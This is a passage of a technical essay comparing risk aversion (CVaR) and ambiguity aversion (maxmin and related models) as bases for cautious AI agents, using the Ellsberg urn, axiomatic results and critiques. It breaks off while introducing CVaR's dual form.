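# Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion as foundations for cautious AI agents

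## Two reasons for an agent to be cautious

Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion are attitudes to uncertainty that economists first studied in people and AI researchers have tried to build into agents. Both involve giving up some average payoff. A risk-averse agent takes the odds as known and makes this trade to avoid bad outcomes, while an ambiguity-averse agent does not know the odds and makes it to avoid depending on them. Either attitude can lead an agent to turn down a gamble or stick to a familiar route, which is why both appear in proposals for safer AI. They are easy to confuse because an observer can't tell from a single refusal which attitude produced it.

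### Risk and ambiguity

The distinction between risk and ambiguity comes from the economist Frank Knight. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind describe risk as the uncertainty of familiar situations, such as dice and roulette, where the outcome is open but one can compute the probabilities. Ambiguity is uncertainty where the probabilities are unknown or impossible to determine. One of their examples is whether the US president will be a Democrat six years from now. Another is the question "are Cydophines also Abordites?", put to someone about to hear a talk that might explain the words. That person could answer "fifty per cent", but would have no basis for the number. Knight used the word "uncertainty" only for ambiguity, which is why ambiguity is also called Knightian uncertainty.

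Risk aversion is easiest to define through the certainty equivalent, the sure payoff that an agent would accept in place of a gamble. For a risk-neutral agent this equals the gamble's expected payoff, and for a risk-averse agent it is lower. Grau-Moya and colleagues use a simple version, the mean payoff minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose one box of marbles always pays 0, and another has a mean payoff of 0 with a variance of 1. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between the boxes, while a risk-averse agent chooses the one that always pays 0.

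An ambiguity-averse agent holds a set of probability distributions, called the ambiguity set, instead of a single distribution. It rates each option by the lowest expected payoff that any distribution in the set gives. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility, and they developed it largely to explain the choices between urns that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. If the payoffs in the second box of marbles are hidden, an agent that works with means and variances has nothing to compute. The maxmin agent can still decide, and it takes the sure zero as long as its set includes a distribution in which the unknown marbles lose money on average.

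All of this depends on the agent having a set of probability distributions. Grau-Moya and colleagues also consider an agent with a single prior (a probability distribution held before seeing data), such as one that makes each unknown marble equally likely to be worth −1, 0 or +1. The mysterious box then becomes an ordinary gamble with a mean of zero and a variance of two thirds per marble. A risk-neutral agent no longer objects to the box, while a risk-averse agent still refuses it, now because of its variance. *Model Uncertainty* (Marinacci, 2015) describes the general procedure, which is to evaluate an action under each probability model and then average the results using a prior over the models. Economists say that this reduces "uncertainty to risk", and Marinacci points out that it ignores the distinction between the two.

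People have long disagreed about whether an agent loses anything by ignoring ambiguity, and the definitions do not settle the dispute. Some hold that an agent is irrational if it cannot put a prior on its possibilities. Others find it odd to act with confidence on a prior that somebody made up.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers more often use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic", which literally mean "relating to chance" and "relating to knowledge" (*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2024). Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment that remains however much one learns. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so data can reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) lists safety requirements among the reasons for distinguishing the two.

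*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) gives the example of an automated taxi that faces both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Its navigation system starts each day without knowing which roads are busy. This uncertainty is epistemic, and it shrinks as the taxi drives around. Delays at traffic lights and pedestrian crossings are aleatoric, because they stay unpredictable however much the taxi drives. The direct route through the city centre is the quickest on average, but heavy traffic and a run of red lights occasionally combine to make it extremely slow.

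Only the right kind of data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, however. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small construction. All the training data come from one place, where every label is a fair coin flip. The agent must predict a label at a second place, where a hidden bit fixes the answer. A million observations at the first place still leave one full bit of uncertainty about the label at the second, but a single observation at the second place removes it.

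Researchers also disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty, even in toy cases. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a learner that has ruled out all but two models, one in which an event never happens and one in which it always does. Its epistemic uncertainty is at the maximum if measured by disagreement between the remaining models, but close to the minimum if measured by how many models remain. Other researchers measure it by how near the case is to the training data, so their answer depends on that distance. Despite this disagreement, it is clear enough that not knowing how a fair coin will land differs from not knowing which coin one has.

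"Aleatoric" and "epistemic" describe where uncertainty comes from, while "risk" and "ambiguity" describe whether the agent has probabilities that it takes as settled. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore not equivalent to risk, nor epistemic uncertainty to ambiguity. A Bayesian agent with one prior over models may know almost nothing about its environment, and so have large epistemic uncertainty, yet face no ambiguity, because it assigns a probability to every possibility. Grau-Moya and colleagues accordingly treat the aleatoric–epistemic split as a subdivision of risk. Marinacci argues that all uncertainty relevant to a decision is ultimately epistemic, because it is relative to what the decision maker knows.

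An agent may become more careful where its knowledge is poor just because it is risk-averse and has a prior. A test that finds this behavior therefore does not show that the agent is ambiguity-averse.

### Agents that act over time

The standard model of an agent that makes a series of choices is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, based on either the current state or the full history. The return is the total reward of one run, usually with later rewards discounted. It is random even under a fixed policy, because the transitions are random. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward, looks for the policy with the highest expected return and ignores the rest of the distribution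 of returns. An agent can also learn that distribution with additional methods.

To make an agent care about the bad part of that distribution, researchers often replace the mean with the conditional value at risk, or CVaR: the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Rigter and colleagues define it for a return Z as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}\mathrm{VaR}_\gamma(Z)\,d\gamma ,$$

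where VaR_γ(Z), the value at risk, is the smallest number z such that the return is at or below z with probability at least γ.

Suppose a policy returns −20 with probability 0.1, 0 with probability 0.3 and +10 with probability 0.6. Its mean return is 4. For α = 0.2, CVaR is the mean over the worst fifth of the probability. The −20 outcome makes up half of that fifth and the 0 outcome makes up the rest, so CVaR is (0.1 × −20 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.2 = −10. For α = 0.5, the worst half includes all of the −20 and 0 outcomes and 0.1 of probability from the +10 outcome, so CVaR is −2. At α = 1, CVaR equals the mean, 4. A common shorthand, "the mean of all outcomes at or below the value at risk", would give −5 for α = 0.2, because it counts the 0 outcome's full probability of 0.3 instead of only 0.1. The shorthand is only safe for continuous distributions.

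Some authors define α the opposite way. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) averages the worst 1 − α of outcomes, so its α = 0.8 corresponds to α = 0.2 in this calculation.

CVaR as described so far assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities. Robust MDPs and Bayes-adaptive MDPs are two standard ways to drop this assumption. A robust MDP allows any transition probabilities in a given set and scores each policy by its lowest expected return over that set, which applies the maxmin rule to whole environments. A Bayes-adaptive MDP starts from a prior over transition probabilities and adds the agent's history to the state. The history determines the agent's current belief through Bayes' rule, and each predicted transition is an average over that belief. The result is an MDP with known transition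 probabilities, which combine the agent's uncertainty about the environment with the environment's own randomness and no longer distinguish the two.

### Two levers

Two levers illustrate the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Each pull of lever A pays +10 or −10 on a new toss of a fair coin. Lever B pays either +10 at every pull or −10 at every pull, and the agent considers the two equally likely. The uncertainty about A's next payoff is entirely aleatoric, while the uncertainty about B's is entirely epistemic. One pull of B would end the uncertainty about B, but the agent could watch A for years and learn nothing about B, as in Young's construction.

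For a single pull, the agent predicts the same thing from both levers: +10 with probability one half, −10 with probability one half. The means are both 0. CVaR at α = 0.5 is −10 for both, since the worst half of the probability sits entirely on −10. No other choice of α would separate them, and neither would swapping CVaR for the variance. Benyamine and colleagues call a risk measure law-invariant if it depends only on the distribution of the quantity it evaluates, and nearly all the popular ones are. Any such measure, applied to the predicted payoff of one pull, must give A and B the same score. (Over repeated pulls the totals differ, because B's payoffs all go the same way.)

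The levers differ in the models behind the prediction. A has one model, with an expected payoff of 0, while B has two, with expected payoffs of +10 and −10. An agent that rates each lever by its worst expected payoff over the models gives A a 0 and B a −10, so it pulls A. How strongly it prefers A depends on the ambiguity set. If the set contains only priors that put between 40% and 60% probability on B's +10 model, B's worst expected payoff is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. If it contains only the half-and-half prior, B scores 0 and the agent has no preference between the levers.

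People seem to treat the two levers differently. In *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, Aydogan, Berger and colleagues (2023) offered 125 university students bets that paid €20 or nothing depending on the colour of a card. One deck was half black and half red, like lever A. Another, closely resembling lever B, was either all black or all red, with no stated odds. There were also decks that could be 25% or 75% black, and versions in which the students knew that the two possible compositions were equally likely. On average, the students would give up 8.4% of their expected payoff to know the odds of the two compositions. Follow-up experiments, one with risk professionals and one online, supported the distinction.

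The effect is real but mild. By comparison, an agent that judged the all-black-or-all-red deck only by its worse composition would consider the bet worthless. The effect is also evidence about how people choose, which doesn't settle how an artificial agent should choose.

Aydogan and colleagues tested one further layer, misspecification, where the true composition might be neither of the two on offer. The students gave up another 5.3% to avoid that. This layer is probably the more worrying one for an AI agent. If lever B can also jam and pay −1,000, pessimism won't protect an agent whose ambiguity set contains only the two original models, because neither model includes the jam.

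### Three places to put the caution

An agent facing levers like these has to combine the spread of outcomes within each model with the spread across models. It can be cautious about either spread, or about the two combined.

An agent can be cautious about outcomes within a single model. In the usual setting for risk-averse MDPs, there is one known set of transition probabilities, and the agent applies a risk measure to the return over random trajectories. Benyamine and colleagues contrast this setting with their own. An agent with two candidate models also needs a rule for combining their scores, and the neutral rule is to average them, weighted by the agent's belief in each model.

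An agent can be cautious about which model is true while using the ordinary expected return within each model. The robust MDP is the most extreme form of this approach.

Caution can also apply to both sources of uncertainty together. Rigter and colleagues apply CVaR to the total return of a Bayes-adaptive MDP, where a bad run may come from a bad environment, bad luck or both. This fits the taxi example, where the worst journeys combine heavy traffic with red lights.

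For a single pull, with CVaR at α = 0.5 as the form of caution in each case, the levers score as follows.

| Where the caution enters | Lever A | Lever B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over outcomes within each model, then a plain average over models | −10 | 0 | B |
| Over models, after a plain average within each model | 0 | −10 | A |
| Over the mixture | −10 | −10 | Indifferent |

The same measure at the same level of α gives three different answers. The top row looks perverse at first, but it follows from being cautious only within models. Lever B's outcome is certain within each of the two models, so the agent treats it as riskless, even though it doesn't know which outcome it would get. Anyone who wants an agent to be careful about its own ignorance should be troubled by this result.

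### One word for two agents

Researchers use the term "ambiguity-averse" for different kinds of agent. Grau-Moya and colleagues use it for an agent that holds a set of priors and assumes the worst one. Benyamine and colleagues define an "ambiguity-averse MDP" with a single probability distribution over models, and apply a risk measure to the expected return across them. They note that using a set of such distributions would require a different formalism.

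*Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2019) uses ambiguity aversion in both senses. It introduces the term as attention to the minimal expected utility over a set of distributions, then models an agent that has one prior and is risk-averse about which model is true. When its risk aversion is weak, this agent minimises roughly the mean cost plus a penalty on the variance of the cost across models. The agent becomes an ordinary Bayesian as its risk aversion falls to zero, and a worst-case agent as its risk aversion grows without limit. The two usages coincide only in this second limit.

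Away from that extreme, the two agents can choose different levers. In the table, caution over models gives B a −10 whether the agent uses CVaR at α = 0.5 or the worst case, because half of its belief is on the bad version. Now suppose the agent is 90% confident that B is the good version. The worst case over the two models is still −10, so the worst-case agent still pulls A. For the agent with a single distribution over models, the worst half of its belief now consists of 0.1 on −10 and 0.4 on +10, which averages to +6, so it pulls B. Each agent is "ambiguity-averse" under some published definition. When a paper reports that such an agent was safer, readers may want to check whether it had a set of models or a distribution over them, because only with a distribution can confidence in the good version offset the pessimism.

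"Risk" is also used inconsistently. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning and found no general definition of the term. The papers used it for randomness in the environment, error states, and costs or constraints, among other things. In this literature, a robot "avoiding risk" may only be avoiding a hole whose position it knows exactly.

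To find out whether the difference between caution about outcomes and caution about models matters for safety, we can ask questions that a theorem or an experiment could answer. Do the two kinds of agent choose differently when given the same options? Does their caution fade at the same rate as data come in, and does any of it remain? When they fail, do they fail in the same way, or does one refuse to act in a situation where the other gambles?

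## What the axioms say

Economists' standard example of the two kinds of agent choosing differently from the same options is a bet on coloured balls that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Much of the theory of ambiguity aversion developed around this bet, using an axiomatic method. Economists state conditions on an agent's choices (for example, that an agent preferring A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), then prove that any agent meeting all the conditions chooses as if it were applying a particular formula.

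### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow. The agent doesn't know how many are black, and the number could be anything from 0 to 60. Someone draws one ball. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes four bets on its colour, each of which pays $100 or nothing.

| Bet on | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball | Chance of winning |
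|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most people bet on red rather than black, and on black-or-yellow rather than red-or-yellow. They choose the bet with known odds both times.

No single prior fits both choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, betting on red over black means r > b, while betting on black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow means b + y > r + y, and so b > r. Suspecting a shortage of black balls would explain the bet on red, but it would also make red-or-yellow the better bet in the other pair. Grau-Moya and colleagues make the same point about artificial agents: a prior biased against the unknown urn doesn't change when the experimenter swaps the payoffs, so it can't explain why an agent avoids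 that urn both times.

Risk aversion doesn't explain the choices either, because all four bets have the same two prizes. However much an agent dislikes ending up with nothing, it prefers the bet with the better chance of $100, and with one prior it can't hold that red is both more and less likely than black. The same is true of a CVaR agent.

The maxmin agent makes both of the usual choices. Its lowest expected payoffs over the possible urns are $33.33 for red, $0 for black, $33.33 for red-or-yellow and $66.67 for black-or-yellow. It assumes there are no black balls when it bets on black and sixty when it bets on red-or-yellow. Oddly, it rates red-or-yellow the same as red, even though red-or-yellow never pays less and sometimes pays more. This happens because the ambiguity set is extreme enough to include an urn with no yellow balls. An agent sure that the urn holds between 20 and 40 black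 balls rates black at $22.22 and red-or-yellow at $55.56, and still makes the usual choices. Any range that runs from below 30 black balls to above 30 gives the same choices.

Ellsberg offered the urn as a thought experiment, and others have run it many times since. Machina and Siniscalchi report widespread ambiguity aversion among actuaries and executives as well as students. In a 1979 series, MacCrimmon and Larsson varied the share of red balls from 20% to 50% and found the inconsistent pair of choices most often at 33%. But people aren't always averse to ambiguity. Ellsberg guessed that many would swap a known 10% chance of a prize for an unknown chance, since the unknown one might be much better. Later experimenters found a similar preference for ambiguity when the chance of winning was low. A maxmin agent would refuse Ellsberg's swap whenever its set of probabilities included one below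 10%.

### The axiom that gives way

The usual choices break the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility in 1954. Write (f, E; h) for an option that gives the outcome of f if event E happens and the outcome of h if it doesn't. For any f, g, h and h′, the principle is

$$(f,E;h)\succsim(g,E;h)\iff(f,E;h')\succsim(g,E;h'),$$

where ≿ means "is at least as good as". If two options agree whenever E fails, what they agree on shouldn't affect the choice between them. In the urn, let E be "the ball is not yellow". The bets on red and on black both pay $0 on yellow. Raise that common payment to $100 and they become red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow, so anyone who prefers red in the first pair should prefer red-or-yellow in the second.

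The person making Ellsberg's choices can justify considering yellow, even though the choice makes no difference if the ball is yellow, because the payment on yellow changes which bet has known odds. Nobody knows the chance of black or the chance of yellow, but together they come to exactly two thirds. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, called the behaviour "deliberate and orderly". In his account, people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies, though they don't expect it. He proposed a rule that scores each option by a weighted average of its expected utility under the best estimate and its lowest expected utility over the distributions that still seem reasonable.

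Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out which axioms lead to the maxmin rule. In their setting, prizes can be lottery tickets with known odds, so options can be mixed. The mixture αf + (1 − α)g gives, in every state of the world, f's prize with probability α and g's prize otherwise. Expected utility in this setting depends on the independence axiom, under which f is at least as good as g exactly when αf + (1 − α)h is at least as good as αg + (1 − α)h, for every option h. The independence axiom implies the sure-thing principle, so the independence axiom must be dropped.

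Gilboa and Schmeidler replace the independence axiom with two weaker conditions. Certainty independence requires the axiom to hold only when h is constant, meaning that it gives the same prize or lottery in every state. Uncertainty aversion requires an agent who is indifferent between f and g to like any mixture of them at least as much as either.

The change is needed because of hedging. Suppose a maxmin agent considers every composition of the urn possible. It values a bet on black at zero, and likewise a bet on yellow. An equal mixture of the two is a ticket that wins with probability one half if the ball is black and one half if it is yellow. Its overall chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the composition, so the agent values it at $33.33. The mixture is worth more than either bet because each pays where the other fails. The full independence axiom rules out this gain from mixing. Mixing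 a bet with a constant provides no hedge, so the axiom can still hold for those mixtures.

Together with some standard conditions (a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, and a preference for options that are better in every state), these two hold if and only if the agent ranks options by

$$V(f)=\min_{P\in C}\int u(f)\,dP$$

for some utility function u and some closed, convex set C of probability distributions. Unless the agent is indifferent between everything, its choices pin down C exactly, and u up to the choice of zero and unit.

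The proof relies on a theorem about separating convex sets with a plane. Certainty independence makes the agent's rating of an option scale with the stakes and rise one for one with any constant added to the option. Uncertainty aversion makes the rating of a sum of options at least as high as the sum of their ratings. Given these properties, the theorem gives, for each option, a probability distribution under which that option's expectation equals its rating and no other option's expectation is below its own rating. C is built from these distributions.

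A result like this shows that anyone who accepts the axioms for an agent must also accept maxmin, and that anyone who rejects maxmin has to say which axiom is wrong. That is useful, but it doesn't establish that the agent is safe, because the axioms don't restrict what goes into C or what u rewards. An agent can satisfy them with a single prior, with a set that leaves out the jam that costs 1,000 when it faces lever B, or with a utility function that rewards doing harm.

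C also doesn't necessarily represent what the agent believes. An agent might think any number of black balls from 0 to 60 is possible, and score each bet by two thirds of its worst expected utility plus one third of its best. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that its choices in the urn problem match those of a maxmin agent with a narrower set. That set is 20 to 40 black balls. The mixed rule gives black 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, or $22.22, as before. So an auditor who saw only the agent's choices couldn't tell whether it was moderately pessimistic about a wide set or totally pessimistic about a narrow one.

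### Softer forms of pessimism

Maxmin gives full weight to the worst distribution in the set and none to the others. Economists have developed several models that are less abrupt. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's smooth model, from 2005, scores an option by

$$W(f)=\int\varphi\!\left(\int U(f)\,d\mu\right)dM(\mu).$$

The inner integral is the expected utility of f under one model μ. M is a probability distribution over models, and φ is an increasing function applied to each expected utility before averaging. If φ is a straight line, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. If φ is concave, the agent is ambiguity-averse, because a model with below-average expected utility lowers its valuation of f more than a model equally far above average raises it. The Bäuerle and Rieder agent, risk-averse about which model is true, is of this type.

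Machina and Siniscalchi work through the urn example using the square root for φ and giving equal weight to only two compositions, sixty black balls or sixty yellow. If $100 has a utility of 1, a bet on black has an expected utility of either 2/3 or 0. The square roots of these values average 0.408, which is the square root of 1/6. The agent therefore values the bet as if it had a known one-in-six chance of winning, whereas a Bayesian would use one in three.

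This agent has a prior, M, which raises the question of what it is averse to. Machina and Siniscalchi argue that if someone can open the urn and settle bets on its composition, the smooth model amounts to being more risk-averse about one source of uncertainty than about another. The agent also must not multiply the two layers of probability together, since that would make it a Bayesian. They describe an experiment by Halevy (2007) in which people who treated a two-stage lottery as equivalent to its multiplied-out version were typically neutral about ambiguity. Perhaps some human ambiguity aversion is just trouble with compound probabilities. A computer has no such trouble, so a designer who wants this attitude must build it in deliberately.

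Variational preferences, from Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini in 2006, keep the minimum but put a price on pessimism:

$$W(f)=\min_{\mu}\left\{\int U(f)\,d\mu+c(\mu)\right\}.$$

One can picture an opponent who picks the distribution to hurt the agent and pays a cost c(μ) for doing so. If the cost is zero inside a set C and infinite outside it, the result is maxmin. Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences are the special case in which the cost measures the distance from a reference distribution μ\*:

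$$W(f)=\min_{\mu}\left\{\int U(f)\,d\mu+\theta R(\mu\,\|\,\mu^*)\right\}=-\theta\log\int e^{-U(f)/\theta}\,d\mu^* .$$

R is relative entropy, which is zero when μ equals μ\* and grows as they diverge. An agent with a large θ trusts its reference model, and one with a small θ comes close to assuming the worst. The right-hand side contains no minimum and gives exactly the same ranking of options as a Bayesian with the utility function −e^(−U/θ). An observer who sees only bets without known odds therefore can't tell this agent's ambiguity aversion from extra risk aversion. The difference appears only when some odds are known, because the agent applies plain U to bets with known odds.

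In the urn example, whether a multiplier agent shows Ellsberg's pattern depends on that division. If the modeller treats the colour of the ball as the uncertain state, with equal reference probabilities, the agent scores red and black the same and the pattern does not appear. If the modeller treats the composition as the uncertain state and the draw from a given urn as a lottery with known odds, the pattern appears. The table uses the second arrangement, with θ = 1. Each entry is the known percentage chance of $100 that the agent would accept in exchange for the bet. The Bayesian, multiplier and smooth agents all consider the two extreme compositions equally likely.

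| Agent | Red | Black | Red or yellow | Black or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Multiplier, θ = 1 | 33.3 | 27.9 | 61.2 | 66.7 |
| Maxmin, 20 to 40 black balls | 33.3 | 22.2 | 55.6 | 66.7 |
| Smooth, square root | 33.3 | 16.7 | 62.2 | 66.7 |
| Maxmin, 0 to 60 black balls | 33.3 | 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

Every agent in the table except the Bayesian makes Ellsberg's choices, but the agents can't be ranked on a single scale of pessimism. The smooth agent values the bet on black lower than the maxmin agent with the narrower set does, but values the bet on red-or-yellow higher, because the square root function curves most sharply near zero.

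Certainty independence makes a maxmin agent equally pessimistic at every scale of utility. Variational preferences drop that requirement, so pessimism can vary with the stakes. With utility linear in money, raising the prize from $100 to $1,000 cuts the multiplier agent's figure for black from 27.9 to 6.9. An agent that becomes more pessimistic as the stakes rise sounds closer to what people want from caution than one whose pessimism is fixed.

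Truman Bewley instead dropped the axiom that requires the agent to rank every pair of options. His agent prefers f to g only if f has the higher expected utility under every distribution in C. When different distributions favour different options, as with red and black, the agent has no preference and stays with its default, which is whatever it already has. This is a recognisable form of caution, but its value depends on how good the default is.

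None of these models fully captures even what people find natural. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, start from a box that Mark Machina described in 2009. Fifty of its balls are red or blue and fifty are green or purple, with no further information. One bet pays 100 on red, 200 on blue, 100 on green and 0 on purple. Another pays 100 on red, 100 on blue, 200 on green and 0 on purple. People tend to prefer the second, where only the split between green and purple matters. In the mirror-image pair of bets, they again prefer the one that depends on only one unknown split. Most of the standard models rule out this pair of preferences. A maxmin agent that considers every composition possible gives all four bets the same score, 50. Akita and Nakamura's agent can narrow its set of priors, at a cost, before it applies maxmin. Narrowing is easier when fewer unknowns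 affect the payoff, and the agent can reproduce the pattern.

### Caution at known odds

The standard form of risk aversion is consistent with Savage's axioms. The agent still maximises expected utility, but its utility function is concave, such as the square root of its money. It prefers a sure $4 to a fair coin toss for $10 or nothing, although the toss has a higher mean of $5, because √4 = 2 exceeds the toss's expected utility of about 1.58. The agent has one prior and obeys both the sure-thing principle and independence.

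A CVaR agent, by contrast, can change its choice when both options are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome. At α = 0.5 it also takes the sure $4, since the worst half of the gamble is $0. Suppose another fair coin is tossed first. On tails the agent gets $100 regardless, and on heads it gets whichever option it chose. The worst half of the outcomes is now exactly the heads branch. That branch is worth $4 with the sure option but averages $5 with the gamble, which pays $0 or $10 with equal probability, so the agent switches to the gamble.

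Both options were mixed with the same prize at the same odds, and the preference reversed. This breaks the independence axiom with every probability known. A windfall that neither choice affects has pushed both results of the gamble into the worst half, where CVaR simply averages them, and the agent has stopped being cautious about the choice in front of it. The agent with the square-root utility still takes the $4, by 6 to 5.79. (Anyone can guess what the CVaR agent will want once it sees the coin land heads.)

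A CVaR agent has a single prior, so it can't make Ellsberg's pair of choices, but it violates independence when the odds are known. A maxmin agent violates independence only when the odds are unknown, because lotteries with known odds are constant across states. As far as the axioms go, these two kinds of caution are separate departures from expected utility, and an agent could have either one without the other.

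Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion may be less separate in people. Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s that people's attraction to certainty leads them to violate the independence axiom even when the odds are known. In *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, Dean and Ortoleva (2012) extended the notion of hedging to lotteries with known odds as well as ambiguous bets, and used it to build one axiom that captures both Allais's pattern and Ellsberg's.

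### Is ambiguity aversion rational?

In 1961 Howard Raiffa gave what became the standard argument against Ellsberg's choices. An agent that makes those choices is offered two deals, each settled by a fair coin. The first gives a bet on red if the coin lands heads and on black-or-yellow if tails. The second gives a bet on black if heads and on red-or-yellow if tails. The agent prefers the first deal's bet whichever way the coin lands, so presumably it prefers the first deal. But both deals win with probability one half whatever the colour of the ball, so Raiffa concluded that "something must give".

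For a maxmin agent, preferring each part does not imply preferring the whole. It rates both deals at $50 because the coin hedges the unknown colours. Raiffa's side sees this as evasion, while the other side objects that Raiffa has assumed the independence axiom, which is what they dispute. I don't think the argument can move anyone who has already rejected that axiom, but it does show vividly what they give up by rejecting it. The hedge also lasts only until the coin lands, which causes much of the later trouble with ambiguity-averse plans.

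In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argued that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs or an aversion to information. They also argued that the sets of priors in these models shouldn't be called "beliefs", because there is no useful account of how they change with evidence. These objections concern agents that act and learn over time, so a single draw from an urn can't settle them.

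*The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* also suggests that people avoid unknown odds out of habit. The habit is useful in real life, where the person offering a bet can often manipulate the odds, but people carry it into laboratories, where it doesn't belong. In *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference*, Chen tested whether the aversion arises because subjects are the less informed party, since in the typical experiment somebody else knows the composition of the urn. When Chen removed that asymmetry and left the ambiguity in place, subjects preferred the ambiguous bet. If this result holds generally, human choices are weaker support for ambiguity aversion as a principle than they first appear, and better support for suspicion of people who know more, which is compatible with Bayesian reasoning.

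The case for ambiguity aversion starts from the difficulty of finding a prior. Gilboa and Schmeidler explained Ellsberg's choices by supposing that a person facing an unknown urn "has too little information to form a prior". Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler responded to Al-Najjar and Weinstein's paper with "Is it Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?", printed alongside it in *Economics and Philosophy* (2009).

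The usual way to make up a prior is to treat the possibilities as equally likely, and Machina and Siniscalchi recount John Maynard Keynes's objections to it. Suppose a one-pound weight has a volume somewhere between 1 and 3 cubic inches. If all volumes in that range are equally likely, there is an even chance that the volume exceeds 2. But the density must lie between 1/3 and 1 pound per cubic inch, and if all densities in that range are equally likely, there is an even chance that the volume exceeds 1.5. An urn of 100 red and black balls has the same problem. One can treat every composition of the urn as equally likely, or treat each ball as independently equally likely to be red or black. Both assumptions give a 50% chance of red on a single draw. But for two draws, with the first ball replaced before the second, the chance of a matching pair is 67% on the first assumption and 50.5% on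 the second. An agent that bets heavily on either figure is relying on its designer's choice of how to describe the urn.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) granted part of this in *Rejoinder*, writing that Bayesian method doesn't establish what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them. That doesn't justify maxmin, because someone has to make up the set of priors too. The limits of 20 and 40 black balls are no better founded than an even prior. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, took a middle position. He agreed that the existing models fail to show Ellsberg's choices to be rational, and proposed that a rational agent should aim at robustness rather than at avoiding ambiguity. Robust choice in his sense depends on context and can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

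In a less formal attack, Nate Soares's LessWrong essay *Knightian uncertainty* argues that maxmin doesn't even provide the caution people want from it. In his Game of Drawers, the agent faces one of two boxes without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B. Drawer A loses $1,000 with probability 99% and otherwise pays $99,300 in Box 1 or $99,500 in Box 2, for a mean of $3 or $5. Drawer B always pays $2 in Box 1 or $10 in Box 2. The maxmin agent compares the lowest mean for each drawer, $3 for A and $2 for B, and opens drawer A, accepting a 99% chance of losing $1,000 when drawer B guarantees a gain.

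The example is sound, and it shows that pessimism about models does not protect an agent against bad luck within a model. Soares proposes putting the caution into the utility function, so that a loss of $1,000 counts for more than its dollar value. A maxmin agent can do the same, because Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula includes a utility function. An agent that maximises expected money would also open drawer A if it were more than five-sixths sure of facing Box 1. The game is therefore an argument against maxmin as the only source of caution, but a much weaker one against maxmin combined with risk aversion.

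Another of his examples is harder to answer. A tennis match is over, and an agent has maxmin ambiguity about whether its probability that Anabel won should be 0 or 1. It will refuse a bet at a billion to one on the player of its choice, because it assumes that whichever player it backs has lost. Choosing the player by coin toss would hedge the bet and make it acceptable, but an agent that needs a coin toss to accept nearly free money is not obviously well designed.

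The essay ends with a dialogue in which Soares asks a maxmin agent why it isn't rich. The agent answers that nature hates it and resolves every ambiguity against it. Soares replies that he has won money from the same games by playing as defensively as the agent when he had reason to suspect an adversary, and playing the odds otherwise. The agent can instead answer that it cares only about the least favourable of the worlds it considers possible, and so doesn't mind being poor in this one. Soares finds neither answer sane. His charge that such an agent must play defensively forever is too strong, since, as Grau-Moya and colleagues note, evidence can bring the priors in the set together until taking the minimum over them makes no difference. The charge does apply to an agent that avoids the evidence, such as one that never pulls lever B.

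His best objection may be that maxmin assumes the worst about an arbitrary part of the agent's uncertainty and simply averages over the rest. The axioms don't specify which doubts a designer should include. In the Game of Drawers, the ambiguity set covers the unknown box but not the 99% chance of loss. If the designer had also doubted the stated odds and included a model in which drawer A always loses, drawer A's worst mean would have been −$1,000 and the same rule would have chosen drawer B.

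## Proofs that the two kinds of caution can coincide

CVaR and maxmin depart from expected utility by breaking different axioms. Several theorems nevertheless show that an agent with one kind of caution can rate a policy exactly as an agent with the other kind would. If such results covered every choice an agent might face, designers could pick whichever kind was easier to compute.

### CVaR as a worst case

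CVaR has a dual form, in which it is the lowest mean that an adversary could produce by changing the agent's distribution. The adversary is an imaginary opponent who may multiply each outcome's probability by at most 1/α:

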